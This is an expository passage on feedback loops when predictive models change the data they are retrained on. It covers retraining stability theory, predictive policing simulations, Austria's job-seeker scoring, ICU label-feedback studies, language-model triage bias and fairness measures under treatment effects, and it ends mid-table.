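Perdomo and colleagues analysed repeated retraining for models with any number of parameters. Write θ for the parameters, D(θ) for the data that appear once people use the model, and loss for the penalty on wrong predictions. Each retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation, chooses

next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A stable model is one for which the next θ equals the current one. They proved that exactly one exists, and that retraining converges to it, if

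ε × β ÷ γ < 1

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit, measured by the least work needed to reshape the old distribution into the new one. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes, and the convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

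In the invented hospital, a model that fits each group's survival rate by squared error has β = 2 and γ = 2. These cancel, and ε is 0.4k for positive k, so the condition requires a feedback factor below 1, which means k must be below 2.5. With k = 1 and lasting bias, three retrainings bring the gap to within a point of its final size.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that no looser condition could guarantee in general that retraining settles, because if any one of the assumptions fails, there are cases in which it never does. Retraining can still settle in a particular hospital when the condition fails. With k = 3, for example, the condition fails, but the gap stops at 40 points because the share of patients treated cannot rise above 100% in group A or fall below 0% in group B.

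Sharp thresholds cause more trouble because a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data. When a prediction falls from 40 to 39 percent and a whole group loses treatment, no finite ε bounds the response. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. No prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1, much as the invented hospital alternated between treating group B and neglecting it.

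*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports two recent results on these harder cases. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when the product is clearly above 1 but finite, a stable model still exists but is computationally hard to find in general. Farina and Perdomo found a partial solution. If the developer updates the model with a suitable learning method, choosing at random among all the models produced along the way is approximately stable, however the world responds. A hospital using this approach would choose between models at random, so two similar patients could get different predictions.

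As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the standard version of the theory also assumes that the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But a ward that has not treated group B for five years may have lost the skill to do so, and the group's members may have stopped coming. In that case, returning to the old model would not produce the same data as before.

### What a stable model guarantees

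In the invented hospital with k = 1 and lasting bias, the stable model predicts 59 percent survival for group A and 25 percent for group B, and patients then survive at exactly those rates. Stability means only that a model fits the data its own use creates. This model is calibrated within groups and needs no further retraining, even though the survival gap is 13 points wider than before anyone used it.

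It doesn't even guarantee a low prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if its loss, measured on the data it creates, is the lowest that any model could achieve. They proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this guarantee can be empty. In their example a model is a single number θ, and deploying it makes every data point equal to εθ. With ε = 0.75 and the other constants set to 1, the loss is

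−θ × (data point) + θ²/2 = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²

Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards 0, the only stable model. The loss is 0 there and negative at every other θ, so retraining converges to the worst model available. The example is artificial, but it meets the condition for convergence, so that condition does not guarantee a good model. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views repeated and take this as confirmation.

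Finding the optimal model would not help group B either. With k = 1 and lasting bias, the predictions with the lowest squared error after deployment are 62 percent for group A and 12 percent for group B. With these predictions, the hospital would treat everyone in A and nobody in B, so the gap would reach 40 points. The average squared error in group B would fall from 0.189 at the stable model to 0.166, because deaths are easier to predict when nearly everyone dies. The stable and optimal models are both defined by how accurate their predictions are, not by how many patients survive, and a developer can improve accuracy by making outcomes more predictable.

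### Patrols that follow past discoveries

The invented hospital records an outcome for everyone. When decisions also determine where outcomes are recorded, a runaway feedback loop can develop even if the decisions don't change the people they affect. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with a model based on an urn of coloured balls.

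Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, and the balls of each colour represent the crimes recorded in one of them. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. A patrol finds a crime on 10 percent of days in East and 11 percent in West. If w is West's share of the balls, a given day adds a West ball with probability 0.11w and an East ball with probability 0.10(1 − w). West's expected share of new balls is therefore

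0.11w ÷ [0.11w + 0.10(1 − w)]

West's share of the new balls is larger than its current share, w, whenever both colours are present. When West has 50 percent of the balls, it gets 52.4 percent of the new ones, and when it has 90 percent, it gets 90.8. Its share drifts upwards until eventually practically every patrol goes to West. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go there 52.4 percent of the time.

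If the two districts have equal crime, the formula returns w. The share then has no tendency to move towards one half, and its final value depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on chance in the early draws. This resembles a feedback factor of exactly 1, where an inherited difference neither grows nor fades.

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding some of the discoveries. The police keep a crime found in West with a probability equal to East's share of the balls, and the reverse for a crime found in East. The chances of adding a ball become

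West: w × 0.11 × (1 − w)

East: (1 − w) × 0.10 × w

If West gets 90 percent of the patrols, the police leave 90 percent of the crimes they find there out of the urn. The rate of new balls for each area then contains the same factor, w(1 − w), where w is West's share of the balls. West therefore gains 11 balls for every 10 the other area gains, whatever the urn contains, and its share settles at 52.4 percent. Survey statisticians make the same kind of correction by giving less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

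Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer went, so they dampen the loop. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true rates, the officer goes to West 53.6 percent of the time under Ensign and colleagues' formula, which is close to the correct share but not equal to it. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, the uncorrected urn using discoveries alone sent every patrol to one district, although estimated drug use justified sending only 56.7 percent there. The corrected urn came close to the right share. Correcting the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing system, also helped, though the results remained noisy. All of this assumes that discoveries and reports reflect the true crime rates. If residents of one district avoid calling the police, the correction may not work.

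A hospital that allocates tests based on past diagnoses could use the same correction, weighting each result by the inverse of the patient's probability of being tested. This works only if every patient has some chance of being tested, so it fails under a strict threshold, where patients who don't meet it are never tested.

### Retraining only on the people let through

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a lender who has every applicant's file but accepts only those whose score reaches a threshold. The usual theory assumes that each retraining uses everyone's outcome. They prove that retraining only on accepted applicants can end arbitrarily far from the stable model, even if the lender's decisions change nobody's behaviour.

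Their proof uses two types of applicant, one making up 90 percent of the population and the other 10 percent, all of whom would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to some limit. Raising θ raises the rarer type's predicted chance of repaying and lowers the more common type's by the same amount. If the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives all applicants a 50 percent chance. But once θ is above 0, the lender accepts only the rarer type. All of them repay, so retraining pushes θ to its upper limit, and the model then gives the other 90 percent of applicants the lowest chance it can. The limit can be any size, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

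Everybody repays in this proof, but the model is too simple to represent that. A formula that could raise both types' predicted chances together would not fail in this way on these data. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that lenders usually end up so far off.

The proposed remedy is to prepare for the worst about the people turned down. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, and training uses a smoothed version of whichever limit gives the larger expected loss. Accepted applicants keep their real labels. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one retraining with this worst-case loss lands within some distance κ of where full information would have led. For a standard logistic model,

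κ ≤ (R ÷ γ) × average over all applicants of the width of the limits, counting accepted applicants as zero

where R is the largest size of an applicant's data and γ is the convexity from before. The bound is small if the lender rejects few people or knows a good deal about those it rejects. After many retrainings, the distance from the stable model is at most κ ÷ (1 − εβ/γ). The invented hospital's lasting bias grew by the same arithmetic, from 20 points to 20 ÷ (1 − 0.4). In both cases feedback multiplies an error that enters anew in every round.

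If similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, the limits on a rejected applicant's chance can start at 0 and 100 percent and tighten as data arrive. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference between two files. If accepted applicants of one kind repay 60 percent of the time, a rejected applicant two units away must have a chance between 30 and 90 percent.

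Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and a penalty for unequal acceptance of Black and white applicants. The average width of the limits for rejected applicants fell to about 8 points. The method's loss was close to that achieved with complete labels, and it ended nearer to the stable model than the alternatives, including training on accepted applicants only. An error of 50% in either direction in the 15-point figure hardly affected the loss. But a lender with a strict threshold cannot learn that figure from accepted applicants alone, and in one experiment the researchers estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

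The method would not help the invented hospital, whose labels are already complete.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated an outcome loop using 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10 percent of the patients died. When the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation changed that patient's label to death, as if doctors had switched to palliative care because of the prediction. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered labels and repeated the process.

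The researchers set the first model's threshold to give a 20 percent false positive rate, and reset it after every update to keep that rate on the recorded labels. On untouched test data, however, the false positive rate of a logistic regression model kept rising while its AUC stayed steady. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but predicted death for more and more of them. Resetting the threshold did not prevent this because patients wrongly predicted to die were recorded as correctly predicted deaths, much as the bank in Pombal and colleagues' simulation recorded blocked honest applicants as fraudsters.

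The usual advice to keep a model updated also failed once there was feedback. Without feedback, a model updated every year performed much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and then left alone, but with feedback the model left alone did better. Refitting on all the data so far slowed the damage because the original labels stayed in the training data. Refitting on only the past year, which an engineer would choose to keep up with changing medical practice, was among the worst options.

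These simulations are deliberately harsh. Of 100 patients, 10 would die anyway, and a 20 percent false positive rate wrongly flags 18 of the 90 who would otherwise survive. If doctors acted on every flag and each of those 18 patients died, mortality would rise from 10 to 28 percent in the first round, which any hospital would notice. The simulations also assume that predictions never save anyone. When the researchers made the doctors more sceptical of the model, the effect was much smaller. A slower version of the loop is more plausible and would be harder to detect.

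In a follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked for choices that slow the loop. On the intensive-care data, a threshold chosen to maximise the F1 score, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, gave a false positive rate of 19 percent. A threshold with a 9 percent rate looked slightly worse at first but led to a better AUC on average after the first few years of updates. When the initial false positive rate was 20 percent, neural networks with more layers deteriorated more, because a flexible model can learn the false labels in greater detail.

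How errors were prevented also mattered. A model that started with a 20 percent false positive rate, but had half its errors overridden at random by clinicians, did less damage over time than one that started at 10 percent and had every prediction followed. Both added about the same number of false labels to the data at first. But the random overrides left correct labels on some of the patients the model was most confidently wrong about, while a stricter threshold spares only borderline cases.

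Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which it makes predictions for current patients but clinicians don't see them. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial cannot detect this problem, because the predictions can't change patients' care, and so can't affect the labels, until the hospital starts using the model.

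## What has been observed in policing, employment services and language models

Adam and colleagues simulated the changes to the labels, and no doctor acted on the predictions. Most of the evidence from outside medicine has the same weakness. Researchers have observed individual steps of the feedback loop in real settings, and complete loops in simulations. None of the main studies of policing, job-seeker scoring or language models tracked a gap between groups as it widened over several real deployments.

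### Drug records in Oakland, crime reports in Bogotá

The best-known study of predictive policing is a simulation. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm behind PredPol on Oakland's records of drug crime. They made a prediction for each day from the previous six months of records, according to Isaac and Lum (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*. The algorithm divides a city into small cells and estimates the crime rate in each one. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula:

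rate now = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the cell, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μ is the cell's baseline rate. Each recorded crime adds risk that fades at a speed set by ω and totals θ expected further crimes. If θ were 0.2, ten extra crimes recorded only because more officers were present would add two crimes to the cell's forecast.

*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that these predictions would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac also used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread across much of the city. The predictions would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, though estimated drug use was similar in both groups (Science News, *Data-driven crime prediction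 fails to erase human bias*).

That comparison is evidence about labels, because it suggests that Oakland's records were a poor guide to where people used drugs. The test of the feedback loop relied on an assumption, because nobody measured how many extra crimes real patrols would have found. The researchers raised recorded crime by 20 percent in the targeted places and fed the result back to the algorithm, as Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports. The algorithm then selected those places more strongly.

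Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, that it uses crime reports rather than arrests, and that people may take drugs away from home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the researchers chose drug crime because surveys can estimate it independently, that the data included incidents without an arrest, and that about 65 percent of the incidents concerned possession. These replies are fair with respect to the mechanism, but they don't show that the effect would be as large for burglary, where the victim usually calls the police and the record depends less on patrols.

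But victims do not call the police equally often everywhere. Akpinar and colleagues studied this in 2021 by simulating crimes in Bogotá, using each district's own rates of victimisation and reporting. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), two different prediction methods both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report, whatever the true crime rate. The simulation did not include police deployment, so it shows the effect of faulty labels but not of a feedback loop. It still weakens the common defence that a system trained on victims' reports avoids the problem.

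An examiner can look for districts where crimes may be missing from the records without knowing the true crime rate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas with otherwise similar crime records. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that crimes are missing.

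### A field experiment in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues had data from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which of the two had picked the boxes. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

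The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's boxes and days when they used the analysts', either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per 100 crimes were 10.7 in the algorithm's boxes and 10.3 in the analysts' in one division, 5.6 and 7.0 in another, and 8.5 and 14.9 in the third. Only the last difference was statistically significant.

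This is the strongest evidence against the claim that such software makes arrests more biased, but the experiment only compared the algorithm with analysts. If the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, the experiment would find no difference between them and an equally biased algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. PredPol's founders ran the study, as noted in a text in the AI Incident Database.

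The design also could not have detected a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same division, so both maps could use any crime records that patrols had added the day before. Any gap that these records widened would have widened in both arms. To detect a loop, the police would have had to use the algorithm in some divisions and analysts in others for long enough that the records diverged. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this use of the software, and say that pessimism may be warranted if the inputs change to arrests or to crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

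Independent studies of predictive policing are rare because the companies have not released their raw data (The Markup, 2021). Journalists at The Markup obtained predictions that PredPol had delivered to police forces, and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not (The Markup, 2021). Because they audited only the software's outputs, their findings don't establish the cause of this pattern, which could be a feedback loop, biased initial records or real differences in crime.

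### Eight simulated versions of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated the whole loop with recorded crimes from Baltimore. Each day for 300 days, the simulation placed officers, decided which crimes they detected, and added those crimes to the data that determined the next day's placements. If k officers were in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime there was

1 − 0.5^k

so three officers would detect 87.5 percent of crimes, and a neighbourhood with no officers would have none detected. The eight scenarios combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and data with or without residents' reports. Where residents did report, they reported 40 percent of crimes in every neighbourhood.

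The researchers compared PredPol's method with the older practice of hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crimes are densest. One version of hot-spot policing used the last month of crimes and another used a year or more. Two of the four fairness measures compared mostly Black with mostly White neighbourhoods, first by their average share of the police and then by that share relative to their share of crime. The other two applied the Gini coefficient to the same two quantities across all neighbourhoods. The coefficient is 0 when every neighbourhood gets the same and rises towards 1 as a few get everything.

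Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six. But it also deteriorated most often.

| Scenarios, out of eight, in which fairness worsened over the 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, last month | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
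| Black–White gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Inequality across all neighbourhoods (both measures) | 8 | 6 | 3 |

By the last day, hot-spot policing with the longer history was the most accurate method in six of the eight scenarios, but a city that judged the methods on a short trial would choose PredPol.

The direction of the drift depended on which crimes were in the data. With aggravated assaults only, PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, unlike in Oakland. The direction also explains why the racial gap sometimes narrowed. In every such case, police were moving towards the group whose neighbourhoods had fewer officers at the start, so the gap could later reverse. An examiner who sees a gap close for a few months should therefore check whether it is still changing.

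It is hard to tell how much of this is due to feedback, because none of the eight scenarios switched the feedback off and crime in Baltimore changed with the seasons over the same 300 days. An earlier simulation, which Semsar and colleagues attribute to Chapman and colleagues (2022), compared results with and without feedback. With crimes scattered at random, hotspots appeared within 48 days when the model learned from its own patrols, but did not appear when the researchers removed the feedback.

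The Baltimore simulation also assumes that the recorded crimes are all the crimes that occurred, that police presence never deters crime, and that the reporting rate is uniform. The last assumption excludes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. The three methods might rank differently if any of these assumptions changed.

### Austria's scoring of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned a system that resembles the invented hospital's 40 percent rule, with job training in place of treatment. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the model, a set of logistic regressions fitted to earlier cases. People went into the high group if their predicted chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months was above 66 percent. They went into the low group if their predicted chance of at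 least 180 days of work in two years was below 25 percent. Everyone else went into the middle group.

The developers published one equation, for the seven-month label. Its baseline is an Austrian man under 30 with at most compulsory schooling, who works in services, lives in a region with a good labour market, and has worked steadily with no earlier unemployment. Adding the published coefficients gives the other rows.

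| Job seeker | Log-odds | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| The man described above | 0.10 | 52% |
| A woman, otherwise the same | −0.04 | 49% |
| A woman with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| A man with a health impairment | −0.57 | 36% |
| A man aged 50 or over | −0.60 | 35% |
| A woman aged 50 or over with care duties and a health impairment | −1.56 | 17% |

The job-seeker profiling model of the AMS, Austria's public employment service, counted care duties only for women. The head of the AMS said the data showed that care duties had little effect on men's prospects, according to Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*.

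The AMS planned to give most of the support to the middle group. It justified giving less to the other two by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly raise their chances of being hired. This means that people in the high group would find work anyway and that the programmes would be futile for people in the low group. The agency planned to send the low group to an outside counselling service.

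Allhutter and colleagues objected that people who already face discrimination would more often land in the low group, get less help, stay unemployed for longer, and supply the data for the next update. The AMS replied that the model merely captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an accurate prediction that a woman of 55 with a health impairment is unlikely to find work doesn't show whether a course would help her.

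The model's treatment of past support complicates the prediction of a loop. Suppose the young man in the first row had one earlier spell of unemployment. His predicted chance is then 68 percent, which puts him in the high group. If he took part in a supportive programme during that spell, his predicted chance is 54 percent. The lower score need not mean that the programme harmed anyone, since advisers may have sent people there because they were struggling. He probably moves to the middle group and gets more help, which can make the lower prediction wrong. For someone near the 25 percent line, a similar drop could mean less help, which can make the prediction come true.

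Economists have since tested the assumption that supporting job seekers with low predicted prospects is futile. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, found that employment programmes helped this group more than those with medium prospects, and that training was not consistently less effective for them. *Algorithmic Profiling*, another evaluation of the Austrian model, reports no systematic evidence of smaller benefits in the low group. Under either finding, moving money from the low to the middle group would not have brought the efficiency the AMS expected.

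The system never went into national use, so nobody can check whether the loop would have developed. It was due to become compulsory for advisers in January 2021, but in August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS could show a legal basis. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, the authority also argued that advisers with less time for each interview would routinely adopt the score, making the decision in effect automatic. The AMS maintained that the score was a second opinion and that its advisers made the decisions.

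A lower court sided with the agency in December 2020, but the supreme administrative court overturned that judgment in December 2023 and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS, finding that advisers kept full authority over the decision (Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025)). The tool no longer exists, although Eurofound writes that the ruling supports its "continued use". The agency had to delete the data and the software in 2020, and its head has said that it will not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The rulings concern data protection law and do not settle whether the model would have widened any gap.

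### When people pick up a model's bias

The Austrian case depended partly on whether advisers would keep their own judgement. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested a similar question in laboratory experiments with 1,401 people, published in 2024 as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people glanced at 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time.

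New participants then did the task alongside the network, giving their own answer before seeing the network's. Their rate of "more sad" responses rose from about 50 to 56 percent. People who worked with other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such rise. In another experiment, participants saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men. Afterwards, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent.

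These experiments suggest that a biased model can change the judgement of the people who use it, an effect that the retraining formulas leave out. If a biased score shifts what doctors believe, switching the model off would not immediately restore the old treatment policy. In the invented hospital, the model could add to the lasting bias as well as respond to it. However, the effects were about six percentage points, on quick judgements with little at stake, and the researchers did not train a second network on data from the people the first one had influenced. An accurate AI also improved people's judgements in the same series.

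### Language models that triage patients

Researchers usually test language models for bias by changing only a patient's description and checking whether the recommended care changes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, gave five language models 120 emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records, each in versions that differed only in the patient's race. The models assigned each version a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5.

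Changing the patient from white to Black altered the triage level in 6 to 11 percent of answers, depending on the model. When it did, the Black version was usually the more urgent one, in 80 cases versus 25 for one model and 99 versus 11 for another. Wang and colleagues also had five copies of a model discuss each case before deciding, in four arrangements. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the group of copies still gave the Black version more urgent care on average, by between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. A difference of 0.05 would result if one Black patient in 20 moved up one level.

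Earlier single-model tests that Wang and colleagues cite, including one by Omar and colleagues (2025), also found that models recommend more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients. This is the reverse of the undertreatment in the lung cancer records, so an examiner cannot assume that a language model's bias will run in the same direction as past inequality.

It is disputable whether the shift harms anyone. The models matched the triage levels in the hospital's records about equally well for both races, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in how much care the models assign. They consider bias in either direction harmful, because urgent places are limited and unnecessary tests carry risks. But the recorded levels are judgements by hospital staff. If staff had rated Black patients as less urgent than they were, the models' shift might partly correct that error,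 and comparing the models with those records could not reveal the correction.

Instructing the team to be fair, or removing words about race before the final decision, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level. By the final decision, the earlier answers already contained the gap. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. None of the 1,983 written explanations from cases where the two versions received different levels mentioned race, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. Giving every copy a text without the patient's race removed the gap by construction and barely affected accuracy, though real records contain other clues to race.

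This experiment on models involved no patients and no retraining. It shows that a description can change a recommendation, which comes before a decision. If a hospital followed such recommendations, Black patients might get more tests and so more recorded diagnoses, but nobody has observed that.

### Models trained on text and images from other models

A language model can also affect later models without anyone acting on its advice, because developers gather training data from an internet that now contains model output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) found that bias in this loop stays fairly stable if a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data, but grows if the model favours the most likely answer.

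Suppose 60 percent of the sentences about surgeons in a training set use "he". A model that samples words in proportion to their frequency in the data writes "he" 60 percent of the time, so adding its sentences to the data leaves the share unchanged on average. If a model instead always chooses the more likely word, it writes "he" every time. When that model's output makes up a fifth of the next training set, the share rises to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68 percent, and after another such round to about 74 percent. Taori and Hashimoto's experiments covered image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and text generation.

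In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot found that training successive generations of models on earlier models' outputs reduced accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups, in some cases even when the original dataset was unbiased. They also simulated a developer deliberately selecting training examples so that each group is represented, which reduced the damage.

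Both studies are simulations with standard research datasets, and the outcome depends on what happens to the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that errors keep growing if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but stay bounded if it is added to them. Adam and colleagues saw something similar in hospital records, where refitting on all the data so far slowed the damage. However, a bound on average error gives a small group limited protection. A model could become 10 percentage points less accurate for a group that makes up 2 percent of the data while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

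## Choosing a fairness measure when the model changes the outcomes

Overall accuracy can hide a large error in a small group, so examiners usually use a fairness measure to compare groups. Most of these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes. A model that guides care changes those outcomes, so its fairness figures can change even if the model and the patients stay the same.

### Which measures move after deployment

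Mishler and Dalmasso worked out which fairness measures, if satisfied before a model is deployed, stay satisfied afterward. They assume that only the treatment policy changes and that the population stays the same, including how each person would respond to each treatment. Under these assumptions, demographic parity stays satisfied because it depends only on the predictions, and the same model gives the same people the same predictions.

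Error rates and predictive values are less secure. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive prediction who go on to have the outcome, and the negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative prediction who do not. Within a group,

positive predictive value = average of p among people with a positive prediction

false positive rate = average of R × (1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p)

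where R is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one, and p is the chance of the outcome for someone with that record. This p is the same mixture of treated and untreated outcomes as recorded survival in the invented hospital, so it changes whenever the share treated changes.

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate this with loan applicants, where the outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner. High-income applicants make up 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. Without a loan, 80 percent of high-income and 30 percent of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by 10, which raises these figures to 98 and 81 percent. In both groups, lenders approve 80 percent of high-income and 30 percent of low-income applicants, so 94 and 45 percent end up owning homes. A model that uses only income predicts that high-income applicants will become homeowners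 and low-income applicants won't. Its negative predictions are right 55 percent of the time in both groups.

Suppose lenders respond by helping the poorer group, and approve 80 percent of its low-income applicants instead of 30 percent. Now 71 percent of these applicants become homeowners, and the model's negative predictions are right for only 29 percent of them. In the other group, those predictions are still right for 55 percent. By this measure, the model has become unfair because more people in the poorer group own homes.

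A second model in the same example uses a number unrelated to income or housing, and predicts ownership for the 31 percent of applicants with the highest values. Its true and false positive rates are both 31 percent in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds. If lenders approve everyone in the poorer group with a positive prediction, that group's false positive rate falls to 14 percent and its true positive rate rises to 35 percent. The model is still useless as a predictor, but it looks informative for that group because lenders acted on its predictions.

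Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, read this result as proof that a model with equal error rates or predictive values across groups in training must lose that equality after deployment. Mishler and Dalmasso claim only that it may. The groups remain equal on these measures if treatment has no effect on anyone, or if the changes in the two groups happen to match.

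### The invented hospital after one retraining

After a year under the 40 percent rule, the hypothetical hospital's retrained model leads doctors to treat all of group A and none of group B. If a prediction of 40 percent or more counts as positive, the standard measures have the following values.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 60% | 20% |
| Recorded survival | 60% | 20% |
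| Share with a positive prediction | 100% | 0% |
| True positive rate | 100% (600 of 600 survivors) | 0% (0 of 200 survivors) |
| False positive rate | 100% (400 of 400 deaths) | 0% (0 of 800 deaths) |

The model is perfectly calibrated within groups, but it fails demographic parity and equalized odds by the widest possible margin. These failures are a good reason to investigate, though the gaps would be just as wide if group B had an illness that no treatment could help.

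### Two worlds with the same records

In a second hypothetical world, treatment never helps group B, whose members have a 20 percent chance of survival with or without it. Group A is the same as before.

| | Treatment helps group B | Treatment never helps group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group B survival if treated | 60% | 20% |
| Group B survival if untreated | 20% | 20% |
| Group A's records after deployment | 1,000 treated, 600 survive | 1,000 treated, 600 survive |
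| Group B's records after deployment | 1,000 untreated, 200 survive | 1,000 untreated, 200 survive |
| Lives saved each year by treating group B | 400 | 0 |

A hospital that lets 400 people die needlessly each year can produce the same post-deployment records as one that spares 1,000 people a useless treatment. Any fairness measure computed on those records alone would give the same result for both hospitals. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain more of the same two kinds of record.

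The records from before deployment differ depending on whether treatment helps. Doctors treated 300 patients in group B during that period. If treatment helps, 180 of them survived, and if it does not, only about 60 did. A hospital that keeps only the latest year of data for retraining discards the records that could show whether treatment helps.

The same ambiguity arises with real patients. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts death within 180 days on 43,274 cancer patients in a New York health system. The model flagged 72 percent of the Black patients who died and 70 percent of the white patients who died. All the ratios between racial groups fell between 0.80 and 1.25, the limits clinical leaders had set in advance, and the researchers found no evidence of racial bias in the model's performance.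 They also suggest that poor access to care and structural racism may raise the risk of death in some groups. In the test data, 15 percent of Black patients and 10 percent of white patients died. The model could have scored equally well whether the higher death rate among Black patients came from more aggressive cancers or from worse care. This matters less for the planned use, which is to prompt conversations about patients' wishes, than it would if doctors used the model to ration chemotherapy.

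### Fixing the treatment, and which treatment to fix

A fixed-treatment measure replaces the recorded outcome with a potential outcome, meaning the outcome a person would have under a specified treatment or under none. The ordinary false negative rate is the share of people with a bad outcome whom the model failed to flag. The fixed-treatment version is the share it failed to flag among people who would have a bad outcome without treatment, including those for whom treatment prevented that outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) defines fixed-treatment versions of true and false positive rates, predictive values and calibration.

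Mishler and Dalmasso point out that fairness measures based on potential outcomes do not change when the treatment policy changes, because a person's potential outcomes are the same whichever treatment that person gets. These measures can still change if the population changes or the treatment improves, and a retrained model needs a new check because its predictions are different.

The examiner must also decide which potential outcome to use, and the choice matters in the two worlds.

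| Target | Group A | Group B, if treatment helps it | Group B, if treatment never helps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if untreated | 20% | 20% | 20% |
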